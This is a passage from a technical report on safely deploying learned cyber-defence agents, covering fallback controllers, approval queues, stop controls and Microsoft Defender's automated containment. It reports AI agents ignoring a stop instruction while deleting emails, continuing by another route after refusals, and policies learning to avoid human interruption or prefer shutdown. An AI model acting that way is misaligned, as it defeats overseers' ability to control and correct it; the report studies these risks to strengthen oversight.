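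The fallback was to stop moving the arm. To find the latest moment at which an alarm would have been useful, the researchers replayed each drop repeatedly, stopping the arm one step earlier each time until the drop no longer happened. On average, the fallback had to start between 10 and 20 steps before the drop.

The three detectors raised the alarm in time for only 52% to 65% of drops, averaged across the five changes, although they scored well on the usual measure, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. Their average false-positive rates were 81% to 85%, so most episodes that would have ended without a drop also set off an alarm. Many of those alarms correctly detected a change, but the policy could still cope with it, and stopping the arm would have left the task unfinished.

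Stopping the arm was sometimes an inadequate fallback. When the box moved by itself, the arm dropped it in 68 episodes, and stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of those drops. Even a perfect detector would not have helped with the other 41. Doing nothing is likely to be an even weaker fallback on a network, where an intruder continues to act.

Later tests of switching to a fallback have mostly used machines such as robots. Jäger and colleagues found that their design kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. Haider measured the last moment at which a fallback would still work, but nobody is known to have repeated that measurement for a network defender.

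The closest result in cyber defence comes from the safety-contract study, which added a program to predict whether the policy would exceed its limits in the next 100 steps. If the predicted risk of exceeding the downtime limit was above 5%, the program replaced the proposed action with a less risky one. Episodes over the downtime limit fell from 13.8% to 5.0%, and the average security score improved from −8,144 to −7,331. The policy still exceeded its limit on firewall changes in 31% of episodes and scored worse than doing nothing. The test covered only 100 episodes with one trained policy.

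The same study shows why an operator should test the triggers for a fallback. It describes three conditions that make its defender wait:

- *Low confidence.* The probability of the policy's preferred action is below a threshold. The default threshold was zero, so this condition could never apply.
- *An exhausted limit.* The policy has used up its allowance for a disruptive action and tries to take another.
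- *Disagreement about risk.* The predicted risks of several possible actions have a standard deviation above 0.7. These risks lie between 0 and 1, and by the standard formula such numbers can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

With those settings, only the second trigger could work. A simple test would have shown this. The invented company should set off each of its triggers on purpose before relying on them.

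### Returning control to the policy

In the original Simplex design, the trusted controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. A network defender needs a way to return control to the policy, because otherwise a single false alarm would disable the policy permanently. But if control returns as soon as the alarm clears, the policy and the playbook may alternate every few steps. For example, one could repeatedly isolate a laptop that the other reconnects.

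*Hysteresis* prevents this by making the condition for switching back to the learned controller stricter than the condition for switching away from it. A thermostat does the same when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Phan and colleagues describe two versions. One simulates the learned controller for a number of steps and returns control to it only if the simulation doesn't trigger another switch. The other waits until the system is well inside the recoverable region.

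The invented company can't simulate its attacker reliably, so it might require 30 minutes (60 steps) without an alarm before returning control to the policy. This works well if the monitor rarely raises false alarms. With one false alarm a week, the fallback would replace the policy for about half an hour each week.

With a noisy monitor, the same rule almost removes the policy from service. If 5% of normal steps raise an alarm independently, the policy keeps control for an average of 10 minutes. The wait for 60 clean steps in a row then averages

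(1 − 0.95⁶⁰) / (0.05 × 0.95⁶⁰) ≈ 414 steps

or about three and a half hours. The policy would be in control less than 5% of the time. The company would have to fix the monitor, because a shorter wait would only bring back the rapid switching.

Waiting alone doesn't make it safe to return control to the policy, since an attacker can stay quiet for half an hour. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control when the system is "safe and stable", but a quiet network may be neither. Before returning control, the company should find out what caused the alarm and check that the alert feed and isolation commands work. Meanwhile, the policy should run in shadow mode so that analysts can see what it would do. If the fallback takes over twice in a day, the policy should not regain control until somebody has reviewed both cases.

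The policy can also regain its powers gradually. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts ideas from the regulation of self-driving cars to automated cyber defence and defines four levels of control: the software only gives advice, takes reversible actions, takes high-impact actions authorised in advance, or stops. After a fallback, the invented company could let the policy give advice for a day, then isolate office machines, and only later request action on servers. Kang and colleagues also propose withdrawing automatic powers after repeated false positives on the same type of critical system.

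If the company retrains the policy before returning it to service, the training data should include the mistake. In a simulated balancing task, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training on actions that would have taken the system out of its recoverable region. The first trained the policy on the trusted controller's action instead, and the second trained it on the bad action with a large penalty. Policies trained the first way produced at least one such bad action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained the second way produced none. The retrained policy is a new version, so it needs a new staged release.

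### How to undo a containment

Switching to a fallback controller or an earlier version of the policy doesn't undo actions already taken, such as disconnecting a computer. Kang and colleagues would let software take reversible actions by itself only if the operator has rehearsed reversing them within a set time. The written procedure should list the dependencies between systems, the access rights needed, the order of recovery and the checks to make afterwards. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software may not take those actions by itself until a later test succeeds.

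For the invented company, the procedure could be:

1. Before each containment, record the host's state and save any evidence that the action might destroy.
2. Give each containment an expiry time.
3. Before releasing a host, look for an attacker who is still active.
4. Release systems in the order in which they depend on one another.
5. Test each service after its release.
6. List the effects that nobody can undo, and assign someone to deal with them.

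The record in step 1 matters because the host may not have been "connected" before the agent acted. An analyst might already have moved a laptop to a restricted network because of suspected malware. If the agent then isolates the laptop by mistake, undoing the mistake should return the laptop to the restricted network. The gateway should also keep separate records when an analyst and the agent both isolate a host, so that cancelling one order doesn't cancel the other.

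Containing a suspected attack can involve several changes. In one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, an agent sees a server renaming large numbers of files and mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware. It isolates the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes an account that the server's software needs. If the operator only reconnects the server, the service will stay down because the account is still frozen.

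An expiry time keeps people from being left cut off because everyone forgot about an isolation. Microsoft's product already has undo and automatic release functions. The gateway should run the timer so that the timer keeps working if the agent crashes. But an intruder on an isolated laptop can wait for the timer to run out. If the evidence for the isolation was weak, expiry could trigger a scan, followed by automatic release if the scan is clean. If the evidence was strong, expiry should alert an analyst and leave the host isolated.

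The operator also has to remove the cause of the agent's mistake before reversing its actions. In Kang and colleagues' other scenario, a clock drifts during maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failures for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation. If the operator restores the credentials before correcting the clock, the logins will fail again and the agent may repeat its mistake.

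### Forty isolated hosts

In the larger group of 2,000 hosts from the earlier example, a rate cap lets the agent isolate 40 hosts an hour. At 10:00 on a working day, a new inventory program starts scanning the network, and its scans look like an attacker's reconnaissance. By 10:20 the agent has isolated 36 office machines and four servers that handle logins, the customer database, payroll and mail, and the cap stops it. An analyst had approved the server isolations because the alerts looked convincing.

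By 10:35 the team has traced the alerts to the inventory program and stopped both the program and the policy. The playbook takes over. All 40 isolations now appear to be wrong, and employees want their computers back.

Releasing everything at once would be risky, because an explanation for the alerts doesn't prove that every host is healthy. If each host has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is

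1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

Checking each host before releasing it is well worth the delay. A check that finds 90% of compromised hosts would reduce the risk of releasing one to about 4%. If each check takes 15 minutes, four analysts can finish all 40 hosts in two and a half hours. The extra downtime would lower the invented company's reward by about 3,300 points if each host returns as soon as it passes. If one released intruder spread unnoticed for the same period, doubling the number of compromised hosts every 15 minutes, the intruder would hold about 1,000 hosts and lower the reward by about 88,000 points.

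The analysts check the servers first, and all four pass by 10:50. The team then releases the login server, then the database, then payroll and mail, testing each before moving on. The agent had isolated the login server first, then the database, then payroll. If the team reversed those actions from last to first, payroll would start without its database and fail. The login server gets the most thorough check because an intruder there could reach almost everything else.

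The office machines follow in groups of four. On 34 of them, every alert came from the inventory scan. On the other two, the alerts began the previous evening. One has a faulty backup program. The other is a laptop that an intruder has been using with a stolen password, so one of the 40 isolations was correct by accident.

The agent had set each isolation to expire after four hours, so without the check the laptop would have come back online soon after 14:00. The team extends the laptop's isolation, resets the password and looks for other machines where the intruder used it. The other 39 hosts are back online by 13:05.

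Some of the damage remains. Employees have lost unsaved work, some customers have gone elsewhere, and the intruder may have noticed that the laptop was cut off. Payroll lost its connection halfway through sending salaries. Restarting the run from the beginning could pay half the staff twice, so the team has to compare the payroll records with the bank's before sending any more.

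## Human approval, override and shutdown

In the example of the 40 isolated hosts, an analyst approved all four server isolations, and all four were wrong. Approval protects a network only if the person giving it has time to review each action, notices mistakes and can stop the agent.

The evidence on whether people notice mistakes comes from experiments with security analysts and lay volunteers, and from one working security team. Most of the advice on stopping an agent comes from government agencies. None of the studies below tested people supervising a learned containment policy on a production network, and the people in the Swedish trial did the defending themselves.

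### Approval, veto and later review

A person can approve each action before it happens, veto it within a time window, or review it afterwards. The biggest practical difference is that when nobody responds, an agent that needs approval doesn't act, but one subject to a veto does.

The NCSC's advice of August 2026, as DIGIT reports it, calls the first arrangement human-in-the-loop. It calls a system human-on-the-loop if people monitor it and can intervene, and human-out-of-the-loop if it runs without human review. Review after the action falls between the last two, because a person checks each action but can't prevent it.

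A veto can take two forms. The gateway can hold an action for five minutes and carry it out unless somebody objects, or it can act at once and let an analyst reverse it afterwards. Acting at once avoids the delay, but it suits only actions that the company can fully undo.

### How long approval takes

Suppose one analyst handles all approval requests for the group with 2,000 hosts and can clear 12 an hour. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies randomly, the average time from request to decision is

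W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the analyst can clear per hour and λ is the number that arrive. (The formula assumes that the gaps between arrivals and the handling times both follow exponential distributions.)

| Requests per hour | Share of time the analyst is busy | Average time to a decision | Requests that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 5% |
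| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 61% |

Increasing requests from six to ten an hour triples the delay, even though the analyst still has spare time. At 12 an hour, the queue grows without limit.

If an attack doubles every 15 minutes, the number of compromised hosts rises by 59% during a 10-minute wait and quadruples during a 30-minute one. Microsoft reports a case in which automated isolation took 128 seconds.

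The table also assumes a steady flow of requests, but an attack produces them in bursts. If the agent submits 40 requests in 20 minutes to isolate hosts, the analyst needs three hours and 20 minutes to review them.

At ten requests an hour, adding a second analyst cuts the average time from 30 minutes to about six. If the company can't afford a second analyst, it can put urgent requests first. If two of the ten requests are urgent, those two take 10 minutes on average and the others take 35. The gateway could also combine requests that rest on the same alerts, so that the analyst makes one decision about 36 office machines. This is much faster, but a single careless approval would isolate all 36.

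Actions also queue for review under a veto window. If the analyst reviews every action in order, only 39% of reviews finish within five minutes at six actions an hour, and only 15% at ten. The rest go ahead because nobody reached them in time. A company that uses a five-minute veto window should therefore record how many actions somebody looked at before the window closed.

Approval requests also compete with the analysts' other work. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts an enterprise's load at more than 3,000 security alerts a day and cites a survey in which two-thirds of security teams could not keep up.

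How much the delay matters depends on the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC expects fully autonomous attacks that cover every stage of an intrusion. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that attacks without a human operator are not new, because the WannaCry ransomware spread within and between networks by itself. But many intruders are slow. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days before an intruder is discovered, which leaves plenty of time for approval if the agent notices the intruder.

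### Whether people catch the mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

In the most relevant experiment, from Microsoft, 167 professional analysts each classified 25 reported emails as malicious or harmless (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's phishing agent and a short explanation, and knew that its "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "harmless" ones about 95%. The other 59 received the emails in an order set by the agent but did not know that an agent had set it.

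The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue, one of each kind, by reversing the agent's verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious" | Analyst gave the same answer | 88% | 82% |
| Correctly "harmless" | Analyst gave the same answer | 86% | 65% |
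| Wrongly "malicious" | Analyst made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
| Wrongly "harmless" | Analyst made the same mistake | 46% | 17% |

A false "harmless" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss a malicious email. A false "malicious" verdict had no clear effect, because the six-point difference could easily be chance. Bono fairly concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, but they still misjudged about half of these harmless emails, with or without the agent. With a containment agent, mistaking something harmless for malicious is the error that leads to a wrong containment.

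Bono also recommends letting the agent close emails without review when it judges them harmless, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. The control group's results instead support hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided, as in the random reviews described earlier. Analysts in that group, who hadn't seen the verdict, missed only 17% of the malicious emails, but they also called 35% of the harmless ones malicious.

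The trial is limited because Microsoft was testing its own product, each analyst saw only one planted mistake of each kind, and 25 emails is a small workload. Bono also doesn't report the third group's miss rates, which could have shown whether the agent's sorting alone made analysts less careful.

Analysts on one working security team were plainly willing to overrule their AI assistant, which is somewhat reassuring. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that drafts verdicts on the team's tickets. The analysts' verdict matched the assistant's on 72 tickets and contradicted it on seven. In all seven, the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had treated a malware sample mentioned in an alert's background notes as evidence about the computer. The figures don't show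 how many mistakes passed unnoticed among the 72 agreements.

Training and context seem to affect how often people follow wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the estimated chance of following an AI's wrong advice on an easy identification task was 8.3% for West Point cadets and 18.2% for the general public. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own job.

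Some people distrust AI advice. The 57 computer science students in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* tended to disagree with security recommendations when they came from an AI. An approver with the same tendency would reject correct containment actions.

People who have to approve many actions can also miss ones they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action individually still let through about 40% of the excessive ones.

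Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance and let through about 60%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and usually said yes when asked. A security team could make the same mistake by marking every difficult case "ask an analyst", which leaves the decision to whoever is on duty.

People also switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents working with users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

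Security staff who took part in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked overreliance on language models as a bigger concern than invented facts. The study proposes an experiment comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without AI help. An operator would want the results before depending on human approval during an attack.

### What an approval request should show

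An explanation can make a wrong request more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), volunteers earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an AI's answers were right. When they saw the AI's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, they accepted more of its answers, including wrong ones.

Even an accurate explanation can make a false alarm seem justified. *PROVEX* (2025), an intrusion detector that explains its alerts, flagged some rare but harmless events, and its explanations correctly showed why it had misclassified them. An experienced analyst may recognise the mistake from the explanation.

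Showing the evidence without the AI's conclusion may work better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts in cases where the AI was unsure. Showing only the evidence and search results improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and hardly changed it when the AI was wrong (64.0% and 61.5%). No other form of help did both. The result may not carry over from fact-checking to security alerts.

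The request should also state what the action will do. In 31 of the 290 file reports, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also stating whether the user can reverse the action. An action that looks reasonable by itself can complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences.

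At the invented company, a request to isolate the payroll server might read:

- 14 alerts since 10:02, all from one security product
- A salary payment is in progress and may need repair if interrupted
- The agent has already isolated the login server and the database today
- A program installed at 10:00 is scanning the whole network

The analyst in the 40-host example might have refused if they had seen the last line. The gateway can fill in such lines from change records and payroll schedules that the policy never reads.

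The gateway also has to stop the agent from getting around a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests and watched the agent continue by another route. If an analyst refuses a request to isolate the payroll server, the gateway should also reject requests to block all of the server's traffic or suspend the account it runs under.

### Which actions need approval

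Bono's figures give a rough idea of what approval achieves. Suppose the agent asks to isolate 100 office machines, and 80 of the requests are correct. If analysts judge these requests as accurately as they judged the emails, they approve about 70 of the correct isolations and 11 of the wrong ones. They therefore stop about nine wrong isolations but also refuse about ten correct ones.

The company's reward subtracts 240 points for a wrong isolation that lasts four hours, so stopping nine of them avoids a loss of about 2,200 points. But if approval takes 10 minutes, the intruders on the other 70 machines have longer to work, which loses about 2,100 points. Leaving ten intruders in place for four hours loses another 7,200. Approval therefore lowers the total reward by about 7,100 points, before counting any spread of the attack.

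Lasting damage changes the result. If every wrong isolation also caused an interruption with a 2,000-point repair penalty, stopping nine would save another 18,000 points, and approval would be well worth the delay. The error rates come from phishing emails, so a company should substitute its own, but the comparison still shows why reversibility should count for so much.

*Reach* matters too, because a mistake that affects one employee is easier to bear than one that affects everybody. The invented company might extend its earlier table of checks to cover slow and fast attacks:

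| Action | Reversibility and reach | Slow attack | Fast attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record more activity on a host | Fully reversible, affects nobody | Act, review later | Act, review later |
| Isolate one office machine | One command, affects one person | Five-minute veto | Act, review later |
| Isolate a server | May do lasting damage, affects everybody | Approval | Narrow block at once, approval for the rest |
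| Suspend an administrator's account | One command, but may hinder the response | Approval | Approval, with a second analyst on call |
| Wipe and reinstall a machine | Irreversible if there is no recent backup | Approval | Approval |

The last action should require approval even during a fast attack, because isolating the machine already stops the attack from spreading. The company also needs a rule for what counts as a fast attack, such as three newly suspicious hosts within 15 minutes. That rule should use evidence from more than one source, because otherwise an intruder or a noisy backup job could switch the whole network to the arrangement with the least supervision.

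*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gateway that first refuses anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and sends only the rest to a person. This keeps the approval queue short, which reduces delay and fatigue.

### A stop control that works

Yan's paper opens with a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and didn't stop when told to. A small containment policy can't process such an instruction.

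The stop control therefore has to act outside the model. In its August advice, the NCSC asks organisations to make sure that they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and to the servers that run its model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. At the invented company, one command could do the following:

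1. The gateway rejects new requests from the agent and deletes any that are waiting.
2. The login system cancels the agent's credentials and open sessions, including those of any other agents it has started.
3. The firewall cuts the agent's network connection.
4. The playbook takes over, and an analyst receives a list of every containment still in place.

The first step matters most, because a command already in the queue can run after the agent has stopped. The second step, cancelling the agent's credentials, matters more for language-model agents than for others, because they may hold several keys and sessions. If the gateway is the only program that can control the network, as recommended earlier, this second step is only an extra precaution.

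Like the rollback controls, the stop control needs an account and a connection that the agent can't restrict. The account shouldn't depend on the company's login server, and the connection could be a mobile link to the gateway. The gateway should reject any containment action that would affect either one.

A stop command might still fail to arrive, so the gateway could let the agent act for only ten minutes before it needs new permission from a separate machine. If the operators lose contact with the gateway, the agent's permission expires. But an intruder can then disable the agent by blocking the renewals, so a missed renewal should trigger a call to an analyst and start the playbook.

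Intruders would also want to use the stop control. The company could let any one analyst stop the agent but require two people to restart it. It could also alert the whole team after every stop. A false stop would then reduce protection for a short time, but a stop that needed two people's approval at night might come too late.

The team should rehearse stopping the agent and measure the time from the decision to stop until the agent's last action takes effect. An agent that acts every 30 seconds can take ten more actions during a five-minute delay. The team should practise at night, with the login server switched off, and without the engineer who built the stop control.

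Few organisations may be testing how they would handle an incident involving AI. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders, only four of whom had tested such an incident. None of the 19 with agents in production let them take high-risk actions without human involvement. Eleven of the 25 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done. The sample is small and the companies are unnamed, so the survey is weak evidence of how common these problems are.

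The person with the stop control must also feel free to use it. In a blog post reprinted by New Business, the NCSC advises organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who can stop it, and to empower and encourage those people to intervene. An analyst may expect blame for stopping the defender during what turns out to be a real attack. The company could promise in writing not to penalise stops made in good faith.

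### Interruptions that distort learning

A policy trained on experience that includes interruptions can learn to avoid them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the policy that would be best without them. They show by mathematical proof, rather than experiment, that whether an agent meets this definition depends on its learning algorithm.

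Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. For Q-learning the target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

and for SARSA it is

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whether or not the agent took it. SARSA uses the next action that actually happened, which may be one that a person forced on the agent.

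Suppose the invented company's agent sees an intruder heading for the payroll server. It can prepare to isolate the server, or it can isolate several office machines nearby. Isolating the machines leads to a total of −4. If the agent prepares to isolate the server and then does so, the total is −2. But half the time an analyst steps in and makes it wait, and the total is then −10. Ignoring discounting and the immediate reward, the two algorithms value the preparation as follows:

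- Q-learning: max(−2, −10) = −2
- SARSA: 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−10) = −6

Q-learning continues to propose acting on the server, although the analyst sometimes stops that action. SARSA learns to choose the office machines instead because nobody interrupts it there, so it learns to avoid the analyst even though the reward has no term for analysts.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary SARSA isn't. They also showed that SARSA can be repaired by calculating its update target with the next action the agent would have chosen without interruption. The gateway logs both requested and actual actions, so the algorithm can update the value of the action that ran and use the agent's own next choice to estimate future reward.

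The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If analysts always stop it from isolating the payroll server, it never learns what the isolation would do. The proof also assumes a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe and list in a table. An agent defending a network sees only alerts and uses a neural network, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply, even for methods based on Q-learning.

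Shutdown can cause the opposite bias. The company's rewards are all zero or negative, so if the training program treats a shutdown as the end of an episode, the penalties end too. The policy could then learn that being shut down is the best available result. The training program should keep counting the network's losses after a shutdown, or exclude those episodes from training.

This becomes a problem when the company trains the next version of the policy on logs that include vetoes and stops. It does not affect a frozen policy while that policy is running.

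### Official guidance and the law

In joint guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies recommend that people be able to interrupt an agent's task, approve important decisions, and audit and reverse the results. The agencies want human approval before actions such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, and they want operators to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also recommend regularly testing whether the agent can get around its human supervisors.

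The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person by default. This is sensible for an agent that processes invoices but a poor fit for one that defends a network, because a containment agent needs the temporary cover described in the previous section while it waits for an answer.

In September 2026, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* addressed defence specifically. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds and loses little when it fails, while a defender has no such signal and acts on the live systems it is trying to protect. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

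The post lists five criteria for judging the risk of automating an action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Predictability is a useful addition to the table above, because isolating a server with undocumented connections is riskier than isolating one with known connections. Speed of attack isn't among the five, so an operator has to weigh it separately. Chismon accepts that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to deploy, and advises organisations to start with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports.

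The European Union's AI Act, unlike the guidance, is binding. Article 14 requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

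Many containment agents probably fall outside these rules. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. But under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. That exclusion would probably cover an agent that only isolates computers at a water company, but it might not cover one that could also shut down pumps. An agent that also evaluated employees' behaviour could still be high-risk, because the list covers some AI used to monitor workers. Recitals guide the interpretation of the Act but do not set rules, so an operator whose agent is near the boundary needs legal advice.

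The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the rules for these listed systems would apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators should check the consolidated text for the date in force.

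## What production records show about automated containment

Automated containment is already routine on company networks, although none of the products below is known to use reinforcement learning. The widely used security product Microsoft Defender has contained devices automatically since October 2023, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*. Microsoft (2026) reports that the feature, called automatic attack disruption, contains more than 81,000 user accounts a month.

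Microsoft lists graph models, boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models among the feature's components, and does not mention reinforcement learning. The production record can therefore show how automated containment and its safeguards work on real networks, but not how an RL policy would behave there. Most of the record also comes from companies that sell these products. There is much less independent evidence, mainly one research paper, press reports and an administrator's account of being locked out.

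### How Defender decides and acts

In attack disruption, Defender combines alerts from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the devices and accounts the attacker controls, and then contains them.

Some of Defender's containment actions are much more disruptive than others. It can disable an account completely, or leave it working but stop it from reaching protected devices. It can also block a suspicious device's traffic. For critical machines it has narrower blocks, which Microsoft presents as a way to keep essential infrastructure running. iTnews reported in *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* that Microsoft began a preview of full isolation for office workstations in May 2026. An isolated workstation can still connect to the security services and any other services the customer has exempted.

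One of the graph models has a detailed public description. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, describe TITAN, a Microsoft system that scores items such as files, internet addresses and email senders from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious). It links items to the alerts in which they appeared, across many customers, and repeatedly updates each uncertain score to the weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

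yᵢ ← Σ wᵢⱼ yⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

where yⱼ is the score of a neighbour and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. Scores that start at 0.9 or above, or at 0.1 or below, stay fixed. If an address appears in one alert with a score of 1 and one undecided alert with a score of 0.5, and the links are equally strong, its score after one round is 0.75.

In TITAN's graph, an alert that led to automatic disruption starts with a score of 1. A wrong containment can enter the graph as certain evidence of an attack and raise the scores of related addresses, including ones that other customers use. TITAN drops each alert within a week, and customers' reports of false positives count towards the scores of individual items. But Freitas and Gharib don't describe any step that resets an alert's score when a customer reverses the containment. An operator of a learned policy should add one so that a wrong containment doesn't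 count as evidence that the attack was real.

### Safeguards and customer settings

Microsoft's safeguards resemble those in earlier sections. Detectors are programs that recognise particular kinds of attack. Microsoft first runs new ones in audit mode, a form of shadow mode, then gradually releases those that meet its quality requirements. Its specialists keep reviewing containments after release, and staff are available around the clock to deal with unusual behaviour. Isolations end automatically after a set period, and customers can undo any automatic containment sooner. Customers can also exclude particular accounts, devices and addresses, though Microsoft advises against this because excluded assets lose protection.

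Microsoft lets administrators choose an automation level for each group of devices, but a customer could easily misread some of the settings. Attack disruption still acts without approval at the level called "Semi", although the name suggests that a person has to approve each action. To prevent automatic containment, the administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft recommends for only a few devices.

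Other software can also undo a containment. Many companies run a program that regularly checks whether every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a program could re-enable an account that Defender had disabled during an attack. The intruder would regain access even though both programs were working as designed. A company that deploys a learned defender should look for the same conflict and have its gateway check that each containment is still in place.

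Microsoft says customers can undo most kinds of action taken by a related feature that quarantines files and stops malicious programs, but some files quarantined from a shared network folder may be unrecoverable. It also tells customers to respond to one false positive by adding an exception rather than turning automation off, which is reasonable as long as the exceptions expire.

### What 99% precision means

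Microsoft says, based on production data, that attack disruption maintains at least 99% confidence for containment actions. It defines confidence as detector precision, the share of a detector's findings that are real attacks. Microsoft describes all of the 81,000 accounts a month as compromised, but if the 99% figure applies to them, up to 810 were not compromised.

Detector precision may also differ from the precision of containment actions. Suppose a detector correctly recognises an attack on one laptop, and Defender then contains that laptop and two healthy ones. Two of the three containments would be wrong.

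An average can also hide a group of much worse decisions. If 90 containments of office machines have an error rate of 0.1% and ten containments of servers have an error rate of 9%, the combined precision is still 99%. The average can mislead individual customers too. Suppose every customer has one wrong containment every ten years, and the average customer has 99 correct ones in that time. Overall precision is 99%, but for a small company that has only one real attack in that time, half of its containments are wrong.

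Freitas and Gharib reported 99% precision for disruption in 2024, after TITAN's introduction, based on customer feedback and specialists' review of thousands of incidents. They didn't publish the number of errors, how they chose the incidents, or how they counted unclear cases, so it is hard to know how reliable the figure is. For example, one error in 100 checked containments would give 99% precision, but the true error rate could be as high as 5.4% at the 95% confidence level. With ten errors in 1,000, the upper limit would fall to 1.8%.

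Microsoft has published much better figures for another product. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes a language-model agent that searches existing incidents for malicious activity that other detectors missed. The agent raises alerts but doesn't contain threats. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 871 correct, a precision of 80.1% (95% confidence interval 77.6% to 82.3%). Precision was 72.9% for alerts about the first stage of an attack. Many of the false positives came from harmless administrative work that looked like an attack.

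That evaluation is limited because its grades came from 208 organisations, while the agent runs at tens of thousands. It does report the number of errors, the uncertainty and the hardest category. The 80% and 99% figures are consistent, because an alert needs less certainty than a containment. The gap between them is why an operator shouldn't connect an alerting agent directly to an isolation command. If each of those 1,088 alerts had isolated one machine, 217 isolations would have been wrong.

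High precision also doesn't mean that a system catches most attacks. A detector that acts only on the most obvious attack each month could have perfect precision and miss everything else. Freitas and Gharib tested their alerting agent for misses by removing every alert about one stage of the attack from each of ten complex incidents and checking whether the agent could find that stage in the remaining records. With the newer of two language models, the agent recovered about two thirds of the hidden activity. Ten incidents is a small sample, and this test can't cover attacks that left no record, but a vendor could use the method to estimate how many attacks a containment system misses.

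Microsoft's *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes a system that recommends containment actions to analysts. The system scored 0.99 out of 1 when choosing among three types of action. But its data came only from alerts that analysts had acted on, and they don't act on most alerts. The test showed that the system could pick the right type of action, but it didn't cover the harder decision of whether to act at all.

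The harm from an error depends on how long it lasts, even when precision stays the same at 99%. If staff restored each of 810 wrongly disabled accounts in 30 minutes, users would lose 405 hours of access in total, compared with more than 58,000 hours if each restoration took three days.

### Isolation in 128 seconds

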